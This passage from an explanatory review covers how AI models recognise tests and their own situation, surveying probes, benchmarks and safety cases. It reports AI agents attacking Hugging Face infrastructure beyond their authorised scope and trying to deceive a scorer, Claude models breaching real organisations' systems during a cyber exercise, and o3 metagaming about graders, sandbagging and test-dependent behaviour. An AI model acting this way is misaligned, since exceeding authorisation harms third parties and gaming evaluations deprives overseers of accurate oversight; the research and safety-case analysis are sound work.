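Agents also had trouble recognising the effects of their own actions, which a robot must do to find its own arm. PHASEONE10841 had started the main message board, but when others began to use it, the agent apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Other agents wrote scripts to report when the scoring program opened a certain file, then triggered the scripts by opening the file themselves and had to post corrections.

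An agent can also lose track of its own past. Some sandboxes reverted to an earlier saved state, and the agent's memory of the conversation reverted with them, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about messages it had sent but did not remember. It could not have discovered the reset by searching its memory, because the reset had erased the relevant part.

The agents needed records outside their sandboxes to find out when resets happened. At first, one agent suggested that the machines were running out of memory, but others reported resets when memory use was low. Another predicted the time of the next wave of resets from very little data and was wrong. Eventually one agent wrote a program that posted to the board at regular intervals, so that a break in the posts would show the others when its sandbox had reset. METR's impression is that this worked, but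 METR did not confirm the details.

### Tests of acting on such knowledge

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces eleven tasks that test situational awareness. Broadly, a model has to work out something about itself, its environment or its deployment, and then use this to reach a goal.

The models failed these tasks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review that rated the quality of 19 studies of dangerous AI properties. The reviewers judged this study the strongest, mainly because its design helps to separate self-knowledge from memorised answers. They found that no other study supported more than a weak conclusion in either direction. They rated the study well for measuring situational awareness and covering its main aspects, but advised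 caution in applying the results outside the test environment.

Overall, they judged situational awareness "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring of the evidence changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring changed it to "weakly plausible". None of their verdicts on the other seven properties switched between implausible and plausible when the scoring changed.

The reviewers argue that failure in such a constrained environment also weakens claims about models in less constrained ones. Whether it does depends on why the models failed. To discover a fact about its deployment and act on it, a model must be able to search a computer, write working code and stick to a plan. Without these skills, it will fail even if it has a good idea of where it is. The models were also from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at long tasks on computers.

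Google DeepMind's later publications suggest that scores have risen. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy for managing severe risks from its models, described the misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". In November, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still listed misalignment as an exploratory addition to four main risk areas.

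The company released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on its tests of machine-learning research and misalignment, including some impressive results, but considered the model too inconsistent. He complained that the company gave no details. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026 to include a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

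These changes make the failures of 2025 a weak guide to newer models. They do not show which kind of knowledge improved, because an overall gain on misalignment tests could come from better knowledge of the model's own settings or surroundings, or from more skill at carrying out tasks.

### Real computers inside a test

Tests can also give a model a false idea of its surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In six of the 141,006 runs that the company later reviewed, a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, each by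 a different model.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it could not reach the intended target, found the real company and mistook it for the target. Its written reasoning shows that in all four it eventually recognised the company's systems as real but continued anyway. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

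Claude Mythos 5 considered early on whether it was on the real internet, and reasoned that if it was, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, for two reasons. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine, and it took the year on the computer's clock, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered this conclusion, and when outside companies' automatic scanners reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

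The clock was right, and the model probably misread it because its sense of the date came from older training data. A model that is wrong about the date can easily become wrong about whether its computer is staged. Suppose it believes there is a 2 per cent chance that the year is 2026, and that a staged computer would show 2026 in 20 per cent of cases. Seeing 2026 then multiplies the odds that the computer is staged by 0.20 / 0.02, or ten. A model that knew the year would expect every accurate clock to show 2026, so the same observation would multiply those odds by 0.20 / 1, or one fifth.

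The last of the three, an internal research model, also treated the machines it reached as simulated for most of its run. Later it noticed that one of them belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic concluded that situational awareness helps a model make good decisions, but that Claude's was wrong. The models correctly believed they were in a test, but they did not know from this which computers belonged to it, and they got that wrong or realised it too late.

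The error was understandable. Anthropic points out that such exercises often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. Given only that a run is one of the 141,006, the chance that it is one of the six is about 1 in 23,500, so assuming a simulation would almost always be correct.

But a model does not have to think a target is probably real before it should stop. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *B* the benefit of continuing if it is simulated, and *H* the harm of continuing if it is real. Continuing is worthwhile only if

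(1 − *p*) · *B* > *p* · *H*.

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the model should stop once *p* exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If *p* starts at 1 in 23,500, a single observation that is 24 times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one would raise it to that level. Opus 4.7 had far stronger evidence than this, because it had recognised the systems as real. It therefore failed mainly in what it did with the knowledge, whereas Mythos 5 reasoned itself out of a correct suspicion.

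Only the most recent of the three models stopped. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that nobody designed the incidents as a comparison. The models were in different situations and saw different evidence, and a cloud account with the wrong owner may be harder to explain away than an unfamiliar certificate. The company also suggests that a prompt listing the systems in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In that case, the models would not have needed to work out the boundary themselves.

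### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident believed

The OpenAI agents seem to have had a better idea of the limits of their assignment. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one of them wrote. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended. It found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent called the attack "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few limited their actions on ethical grounds, and one decided not to take part. Like Opus 4.7, most of these agents continued despite having the relevant knowledge.

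The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Much of what they did on the message board, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about or deceive the scorer. Scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer, so no agent could observe the scorer during the run. They relied instead on a general description that did not fit their case.

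Some agents also thought that the scorer, or the programs they had to attack for their tasks, might be hosted at Hugging Face or reachable from there. METR could not determine why. The newcomer that had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes thought the two systems were probably separate, but still asked other agents to look for a connection. They found none. It is therefore unclear how many agents believed there was a connection and how many only thought it worth checking. METR's AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour linked 97 of them to an interest in the scorer, but METR did not inspect these labels in detail, and they record apparent motives rather than beliefs about where the scorer was.

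METR relied on AI agents for much of the investigation because there were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, and made errors that METR sometimes took a while to notice. The direct quotations are firmer evidence because they show what an agent in the incident wrote, but it is a further inference that the agent acted because of what it wrote.

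Some agents correctly distinguished the log files of their actions from the text that the network receives. The logs were in their sandboxes, and the agents could edit them. One agent noted that its "internal context" did not come from these files, so changing them would not change what it remembered. Several also judged that the scorer would probably use some other record.

That text can be false. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked command results, though as far as METR could tell they did so only in small experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agent had arranged the substitution, so it knew the original command never ran. A model unaware of such a substitution could not tell from a more plausible false result alone that its command had never run.

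## How a model tells a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than in ordinary use. Researchers use the term for three things that a model can have separately. The model may be able to identify whether a transcript of a conversation comes from a test. Its activations may differ between test prompts and ordinary ones, whether or not this affects what it writes. Or it may conclude that it is currently being tested.

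A model locates itself only when it judges whether its own current conversation is a test. Suppose a researcher shows a model the record of somebody's real chat about a holiday and asks whether the chat comes from a test. The correct answer is no, even though the model is being tested as it answers. It could sort thousands of transcripts without considering its own position, much as a historian can date old letters without knowing today's date. A model that sorts transcripts badly can also know that it is being tested, if this is stated in its prompt.

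### Sorting transcripts

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which from real use. The highest AUROC was 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work and 0.83 overall. People did better overall, scoring about 0.92 according to Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026).

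*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement with 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests, including ones that developers cite in recent system cards (their reports on new models). The other 333 came from real use, such as public chat logs and coding sessions. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark or came from a product in use. The transcript's score, called P(eval), is the share of answers in which the model judged it to be a test. Here is a made-up example with four transcripts and five questions.

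| Transcript | Answers of "test" | P(eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 4 | 0.8 |
| Test B | 2 | 0.4 |
| Real chat C | 3 | 0.6 |
| Real chat D | 0 | 0.0 |

The AUROC compares every test with every real chat. Test A scores higher than both chats, and test B scores higher than chat D but not chat C, so the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. If the word "evaluation" in the questions biased the model towards judging transcripts to be tests and added 0.2 to every score, neither their order nor the AUROC would change. Li and colleagues chose this measure for that reason, though they note that it does not correct for questions that bias some scores more than others.

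The style of the real chats can also change the result. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts written by the same six models, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in P(eval), when it should have accounted for none. In the example, suppose Claude had written the assistant's side of chat C and its style lowered the chat's score from 0.6 to 0.2. The AUROC would rise to 1.0, even though the judge was no better at recognising tests.

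The effect had little to do with models recognising their own writing, because judges gave nearly the same average score to transcripts from their own model family as to transcripts from other families. The effect also remained when Li and colleagues had the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family where these exist.

The question "is this a test?" can be ambiguous when a benchmark consists of realistic software problems or office tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from such benchmarks, it almost never identified them as tests, but it did so more than 89 per cent of the time when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, because a task that a tester put in a benchmark may well be one that someone needs done.

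Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

### From a transcript to the present conversation

Even when a conversation looks like a test to a model, the model needs to know how often it is tested before it can conclude that it is probably in one. Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real conversations as tests. In Li and colleagues' collection, where 55 per cent of the transcripts come from tests, 92 per cent of the conversations it classified as tests would be tests. If only one in 1,000 of its own conversations were a test, that figure would be less than 1 per cent.

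The conversation doesn't show how often the model is tested, which depends on whether the developer has released it yet and how people are using it. A model that believes it is unreleased should expect tests much more often than one that knows it has millions of users, so what it should conclude from the same prompt depends partly on what it knows about its identity and the date. A model can also correctly conclude that it is being tested but misjudge how far the test extends, as happened when Claude models mistook a real network for part of an exercise.

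### What a probe detects

Researchers can look for the distinction in a model's activations without asking it anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer, they averaged the differences in activations at the last token,

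*v* = (1/16) Σ (*a*(real) − *a*(test)),

and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along *v*. Lower scores meant that a prompt was more test-like.

They then tried the probe on 100 real chats and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions gave about 0.5 at every layer. But in the largest model, the probe could separate the two sets from the last token only in the first few layers, and at several layers of the OLMo models it did worse than chance. Reporting the best of many layers also makes a probe look somewhat better than it is.

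The chats and the MASK prompts differ in topic, style and length as well as in purpose. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this but think the probe is unlikely to depend on those other features, because its 16 pairs were matched on all three. Matching rules out such differences within the pairs, but telling the model about an evaluator could still move its activations in the same direction as exam-like writing does.

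Devbunova tested how much an ordinary probe depends on format. She trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the tests and user requests of similar length as the real use. She then rewrote real requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark as conversational tests. She trained a second probe on all four groups, so that it could not rely on format to tell tests from real use. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

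| Prompts | Usual training (%) | Format balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational tests | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. When Devbunova rewrote real requests in an academic tone without that layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

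She takes the second probe's success as evidence that a probe can learn the difference in purpose once format is controlled. But all its conversational tests were opening lines from a single dataset and contained little to suggest a test, and the prompts used to check it came from the same four groups as its training prompts. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the groups. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test, although testers use these collections of harmful requests to check whether models refuse.

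Format also misleads models when they give their own verdicts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested 37 open models on Needham's chat transcripts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). The best model scored 0.714, compared with the 0.819 they report for people. On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, the best score was 0.622. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

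The Situational Awareness Dataset includes questions about whether a prompt is part of a process developers use to oversee the model. When Nayan and colleagues reworded the prompts, the Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe trained on its activations for the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that rewording disrupts the answer but leaves the underlying representation intact. But the rewording kept each prompt's meaning, so the probe could also have relied on subject matter.

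They found some evidence that a model uses this information. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along a test direction at three layers at once, its AUROC on transcripts fell by up to 0.12. Random pushes had no such effect. They also tried pushes at a single layer on other models, which changed almost nothing.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation for only 1 of the 15 pairs, which suggests that these methods don't all measure one ability. A model's score on ordinary transcripts did not correlate significantly with its score when format was controlled (−0.18) or with how well a probe on its activations could separate tests from real use (−0.11).

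### Whether larger models are more aware

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness grows consistently with model size across model families. According to Devbunova, the study used probes on models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found a power-law relationship, in which each doubling in size multiplies the measure by about the same factor.

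Her result for format is a reason for caution, because a probe on a larger model could do better just by detecting the layout more clearly. She studied only one model, so she did not test whether this explains the trend.

Nayan and colleagues found a much weaker effect of size on models' own verdicts. AUROC rose by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning, a form of post-training, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. At that rate, matching the gain from instruction tuning would take a base model with 5 to 270 times as many parameters. Letting models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

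Both findings can be true because one concerns what a probe can detect and the other concerns what a model says when asked. Among the commercial models that Li and colleagues tested, the newest in each family always scored highest. But newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, and developers seldom publish the size, so this result does not help separate the effects of size and training.

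### What each training stage contributes

The clearest evidence of when the distinction appears comes from the published OLMo copies. Heidari and colleagues found that the base models already separated tests from real chats. By contrast, the base model showed essentially no difference in its treatment of its own words. A likely reason is that a base model has read many exam questions and conversations, so it can learn how they differ without knowing anything about itself.

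Supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer and changed its direction. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and that of the later copies was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 0.83 for the 32-billion one, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. DPO and reinforcement learning left the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of at least 0.998 among the copies made after fine-tuning and these two stages.

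How often a model mentions tests can rise and fall over training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of the model 444 safety prompts, with eight attempts at each. They used a language model to search the chains of thought, the reasoning written out before each answer, for remarks that this might be a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2 per cent contained one. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about 1.5 times on average between the start and end of that stage.

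The developers caused the increase during fine-tuning, apparently by accident. The example answers came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21 per cent of its answers to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. OLMo learned to write such remarks by copying them.

The drop after DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8 per cent of the preferred answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8 per cent is still lower than 21 per cent. A commenter on their post objects that DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, so the rate should have risen regardless of the absolute figures. The drop may also depend on the prompts. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment with MASK, the 32-billion-parameter model hinted at or mentioned being tested in 3.4 per cent of its outputs before DPO and 3.8 per cent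 after.

The developers have not released the answers the model produced during reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot check whether remarks about tests earned a higher reward.

### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI has reported a larger rise in o3, one of its reasoning models. When researchers gave o3 alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one part of its reinforcement learning. That part aimed only to improve the model's capabilities and took place before any safety training, and none of its tasks were alignment tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, first described this training in a joint paper in September 2025.

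*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, re-examines this run. On difficult engineering tasks, the model never said at any point in the run that it was in an alignment test, so it had not started saying this on every kind of task. It also did not become significantly better at sorting transcripts into tests and real use when asked afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training changed how often the model used an ability it already had, rather than the ability itself.

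A broader habit, which they call metagaming, did increase on both kinds of task. The term comes from tabletop games, where it refers to players using knowledge from outside the story. A model metagames when it reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor it, beyond what the scenario describes. It can do so without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use, and its reasoning can be wrong. In one chain of thought, o3 speculated about how "the evaluation" and "the training environment" might score it, as if these were the same thing.

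In one pair of experiments, a model's reasoning about being evaluated depended on its incentives. The model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated. In the first, a score above a threshold would stop its release, while in the second, a score below the threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. The model knew equally well in both versions that it was being tested, so the versions differed in whether it used that knowledge.

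Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also occurred in a scenario where the length stayed about the same. Some of the reasoning is harder to interpret. The model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found many of these only by reading transcripts by hand. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

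Anthropic saw test awareness appear in the later part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* quotes preliminary results from Apollo Research, in which an early version of the model referred unambiguously to being tested in 58 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Li and colleagues say the card reports a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over training.

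When Anthropic searched the model's behaviour during that training, it found similar remarks, mainly in environments about high-stakes alignment problems for agents. One read, "I'm facing what appears to be a decision point designed to test my alignment". A smaller review of its tests for dangerous capabilities found no such remarks, as with o3 on engineering tasks.

These remarks generally implied that the model was being evaluated, when it was actually being trained. The model had recognised that the situation was artificial but misjudged the stage, which matters because only training changes the model. Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness requires a model to recognise its current stage, so this is partial situational awareness at best.

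Sonnet 4.5's remarks are also less clearly emergent than o3's. Some of its training environments resembled the alignment tests, so it could have learned what such scenarios look like and how developers reward behaviour in them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a recorded talk, argues that badly designed environments don't fully explain the effect. It cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that was trained with a different procedure but showed a similar level of spoken awareness.

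### Awareness that a model does not mention

Counting a model's remarks about tests shows only how often it mentions them. To compare this method with their probe, Heidari and colleagues had each model answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times. GPT-5.4 graded each output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because of that awareness). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs received a 0.

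A prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The strongest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce. However, the comparison was difficult. All 1,000 prompts came from the same benchmark, so the probe had to rank tests by how test-like they were, and hardly any outputs mentioned a test.

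The measured rate of awareness also depends heavily on the grader's instructions. With a looser prompt and a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 found signs of awareness in 57 to 67 per cent of outputs from the post-trained OLMo models, compared with 3 to 6 per cent under the stricter scheme. The researchers read 80 outputs that GPT-5.4 had rated highly only under the looser prompt, and just four mentioned any kind of evaluation. In most of the others, the model was reasoning about its instructions, for example about how a supermarket manager should answer a customer. Rates of spoken awareness from different studies are therefore comparable only if the graders used similar rules.

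The probe didn't predict when models would remark on being evaluated, but pushing activations towards its test side produced such remarks. The average grade rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller OLMo model and 0.2 in the larger one, while Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and sometimes returned nothing. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the direction can influence what models say about being evaluated. But they built the direction from prompts that mentioned evaluators, so the push may have made the models talk about evaluation without making them believe they were being evaluated.

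Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried to steer o3 using contrasting prompts from the same earlier study that Heidari and colleagues used. Depending on the test, steering in either direction could make the model behave better or worse. They take this to suggest that the contrast between evaluation and deployment is the wrong concept for describing what o3 represents.

Developers now report both spoken and unspoken recognition of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes a passage from the system card saying that the model's internal recognition of tests became more pronounced during training, including where the model did not mention it. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's reason for omitting the full results of three scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it was being tested, and because the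 scenarios were so similar, Anthropic expected that it recognised the others silently.

In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Devbunova's results are a reason to check, for any such finding, whether the tests and the real conversations also differed in format.

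A fall in spoken awareness is just as hard to interpret. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify records, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of the capabilities run to 2.7 per cent in the released version, and its misbehaviour nearly disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or had learned not to write such thoughts down. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

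The reasoning also appears in real use. Using monitors followed by manual checks, OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and about 0.03 per cent of the assistant's messages in a sample from ChatGPT. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed that it knew it was in deployment.

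## What the separate forms mean for safety evaluations

Different kinds of harmful behaviour require different kinds of self-locating knowledge. To behave well only when someone is watching, a model has to recognise tests, but it doesn't need to know anything about the computer it runs on. To copy its weights to an outside server, it has to find out where they are and how to reach them, but it could try this without considering whether it was being tested. Neither behaviour requires accurate introspection, so a model could do both without knowing which of its experts had handled a word.

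| Harmful behaviour | What the model has to know about its own situation |
|---|---|
| Behaving well only in tests | Whether this is a test |
| Failing a test of dangerous abilities on purpose (sandbagging) | Whether this is a test, and which abilities it measures |
| Copying its weights to another server | Where its weights are, and which computers it can reach |
| Resisting shutdown | Which process or instruction would stop its own run |
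| Coordinating with other copies | Which messages come from other runs |
| Persuading a user of something false | Nothing |

These are the minimum requirements for a model that acts deliberately and without help. Recognising tests would make the other behaviours more dangerous, because the model could wait to act until nobody was testing it.

A model can pass safety tests even without recognising them, if it misbehaves very rarely. Suppose it acts on a harmful goal at random in one conversation out of 100,000. There is a 99 per cent chance that 1,000 tests will reveal nothing, but in a million real conversations it will misbehave about ten times. This only requires the ability to act at a very low rate. Since one run cannot keep count of what the others have done, each would have to decide by something like chance.

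### Ruling out harm because an ability is missing

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to show that it is unable to cause a certain kind of harm. This is called an inability argument, and it is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The premises of an inability argument are that the harm requires a certain ability and that the model lacks it. If both are true, the developer can rule out the harm without showing that the model has good aims.

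Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, observed that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments. They distinguish scheming inability, meaning that a model cannot covertly pursue aims of its own, from harm inability, meaning that it could not cause unacceptable harm even if it did. Testers break the behaviour down into the abilities it requires, devise tasks for each and combine the results to estimate the probability that the model has all of them.

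Google DeepMind used its own tests of stealth and situational awareness to make an argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a version of the argument for a coding agent and divides situational awareness into three parts. The model must know facts about language models and their deployment, relate those facts to its objectives, and actively seek information about its current deployment and oversight.

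On this definition, a model that never looks for information about its deployment lacks situational awareness. But it might still recognise from the prompt alone that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Anyone making an inability argument therefore has to show that the harm in question requires the form of knowledge the model lacks.

Requiring two abilities makes the argument stronger, though by less than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. If testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has enough stealth and a 30 per cent chance that it has enough situational awareness, the chance that it has both is at most 20 per cent. It would be 6 per cent if the abilities were independent. But both draw on general skill at planning and using computers, so a model with one is more likely to have the other, and the true figure may be well above 6 per cent.

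Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in DeepMind's argument. They did not accept that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Neither failure required deception, because the software had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed. Barrett and colleagues also found that the sources DeepMind cited on situational awareness show at most that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, and do not establish that severe harm requires a basic level of it.

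The premise that a model lacks an ability usually rests on failed tests, but a model with the ability may fail because the testers did not draw it out. Suppose testers start with even odds that a model has some ability, and that a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would fail only 10 per cent of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has it to about 9 per cent. If clumsy prompts would make a capable model fail 60 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 37.5 per cent. Ten more failures add little evidence if the same prompts caused them all. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks basic situational awareness in deployment.

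Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges the same problem. Anthropic argues that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests. In SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when it could reason in writing while a monitor watched, and 16 per cent without such reasoning. Anthropic concludes that it would almost certainly catch a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal. However, it adjusted only the prompts, and training the model for the task might have raised the score. Another test asked the model to misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic put no confidence in the results because it had drawn out so little of the model's ability.

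Anthropic also points to the model's careless mistakes. Opus 4.6 sometimes miscalculated dates, ignored tools it had or deleted files by accident, and it would have to be more reliable than that to hide a goal across many tests. This evidence is indirect, but it does not depend on the model failing to recognise tests.

A model might also fail a test on purpose. In one of Anthropic's exercises, an automated audit identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 versions of an older Claude model instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed quietly did poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company's warning that subtle sandbagging could easily escape such a check if the model did not mention it. This problem especially affects arguments that a model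 is safe because it lacks situational awareness. To fail on purpose, a model must recognise the test, and a model that can do so could also hide what it knows about its machine or its deployment.

A model that lacks an ability may still get help from outside the network. A model that does not know the date can read a clock, and one run can learn about its surroundings from other runs, as in the Hugging Face incident. A person who wants to cause harm can also tell the model where it is. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's argument covered the network alone or also its tools and long-term memory.

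An inability argument also becomes outdated. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so developers are working to improve the same abilities that the argument depends on models lacking. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case list the observations that would invalidate it. If the argument is that a model lacks knowledge of the machine, one such observation would be a newer model finding its own weights during a test.

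### How suspicion changes test results

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the size of the error depends on how often it suspects one in each setting. Suppose it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it believes the setting is real and 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. It suspects 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real uses. Its rates of misbehaviour are then:

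- in tests, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent;
- in deployment, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 per cent.

The tests show about a third of the true rate. In general, the gap between deployment and tests is

(*s*ₜ − *s*ᵣ) · (*a* − *b*),

where *s*ₜ and *s*ᵣ are the shares of tests and real uses that the model suspects, *a* is its rate of misbehaviour when it believes the setting is real, and *b* is its rate when it suspects a test. Here the gap is 0.6 × 9, or 5.4 percentage points.

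The gap disappears if either difference is zero. A model that also suspected 80 per cent of real uses of being tests would misbehave 2.8 per cent of the time in both settings, so the tests would be accurate. They would also be accurate if suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour. Developers therefore can't use the detection scores in the previous section to work out how misleading their tests are, because those scores measure only how well a model can separate the two settings when asked.

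The average can also hide the most important cases. Tests of catastrophic behaviour often use dramatic scenarios that rarely occur in ordinary work. If the model suspects a test in 99 per cent of these scenarios, its measured rate is 1.09 per cent, and the testers learn almost nothing about how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 document from Anthropic, report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the tests seemed unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong post, names the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises Anthropic for treating this as a minor procedural matter.

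The decision makes sense if passing the tests would have been poor evidence of alignment. Suppose a well-aligned model would pass 99 per cent of the time and a misaligned model that suspected a test would pass 98 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by only about 1.01 (0.99 / 0.98). But researchers can't tell from frequent remarks about tests alone whether a model would behave differently without its suspicion. They have to change the suspicion and compare the model's behaviour.

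### Changing what the model suspects

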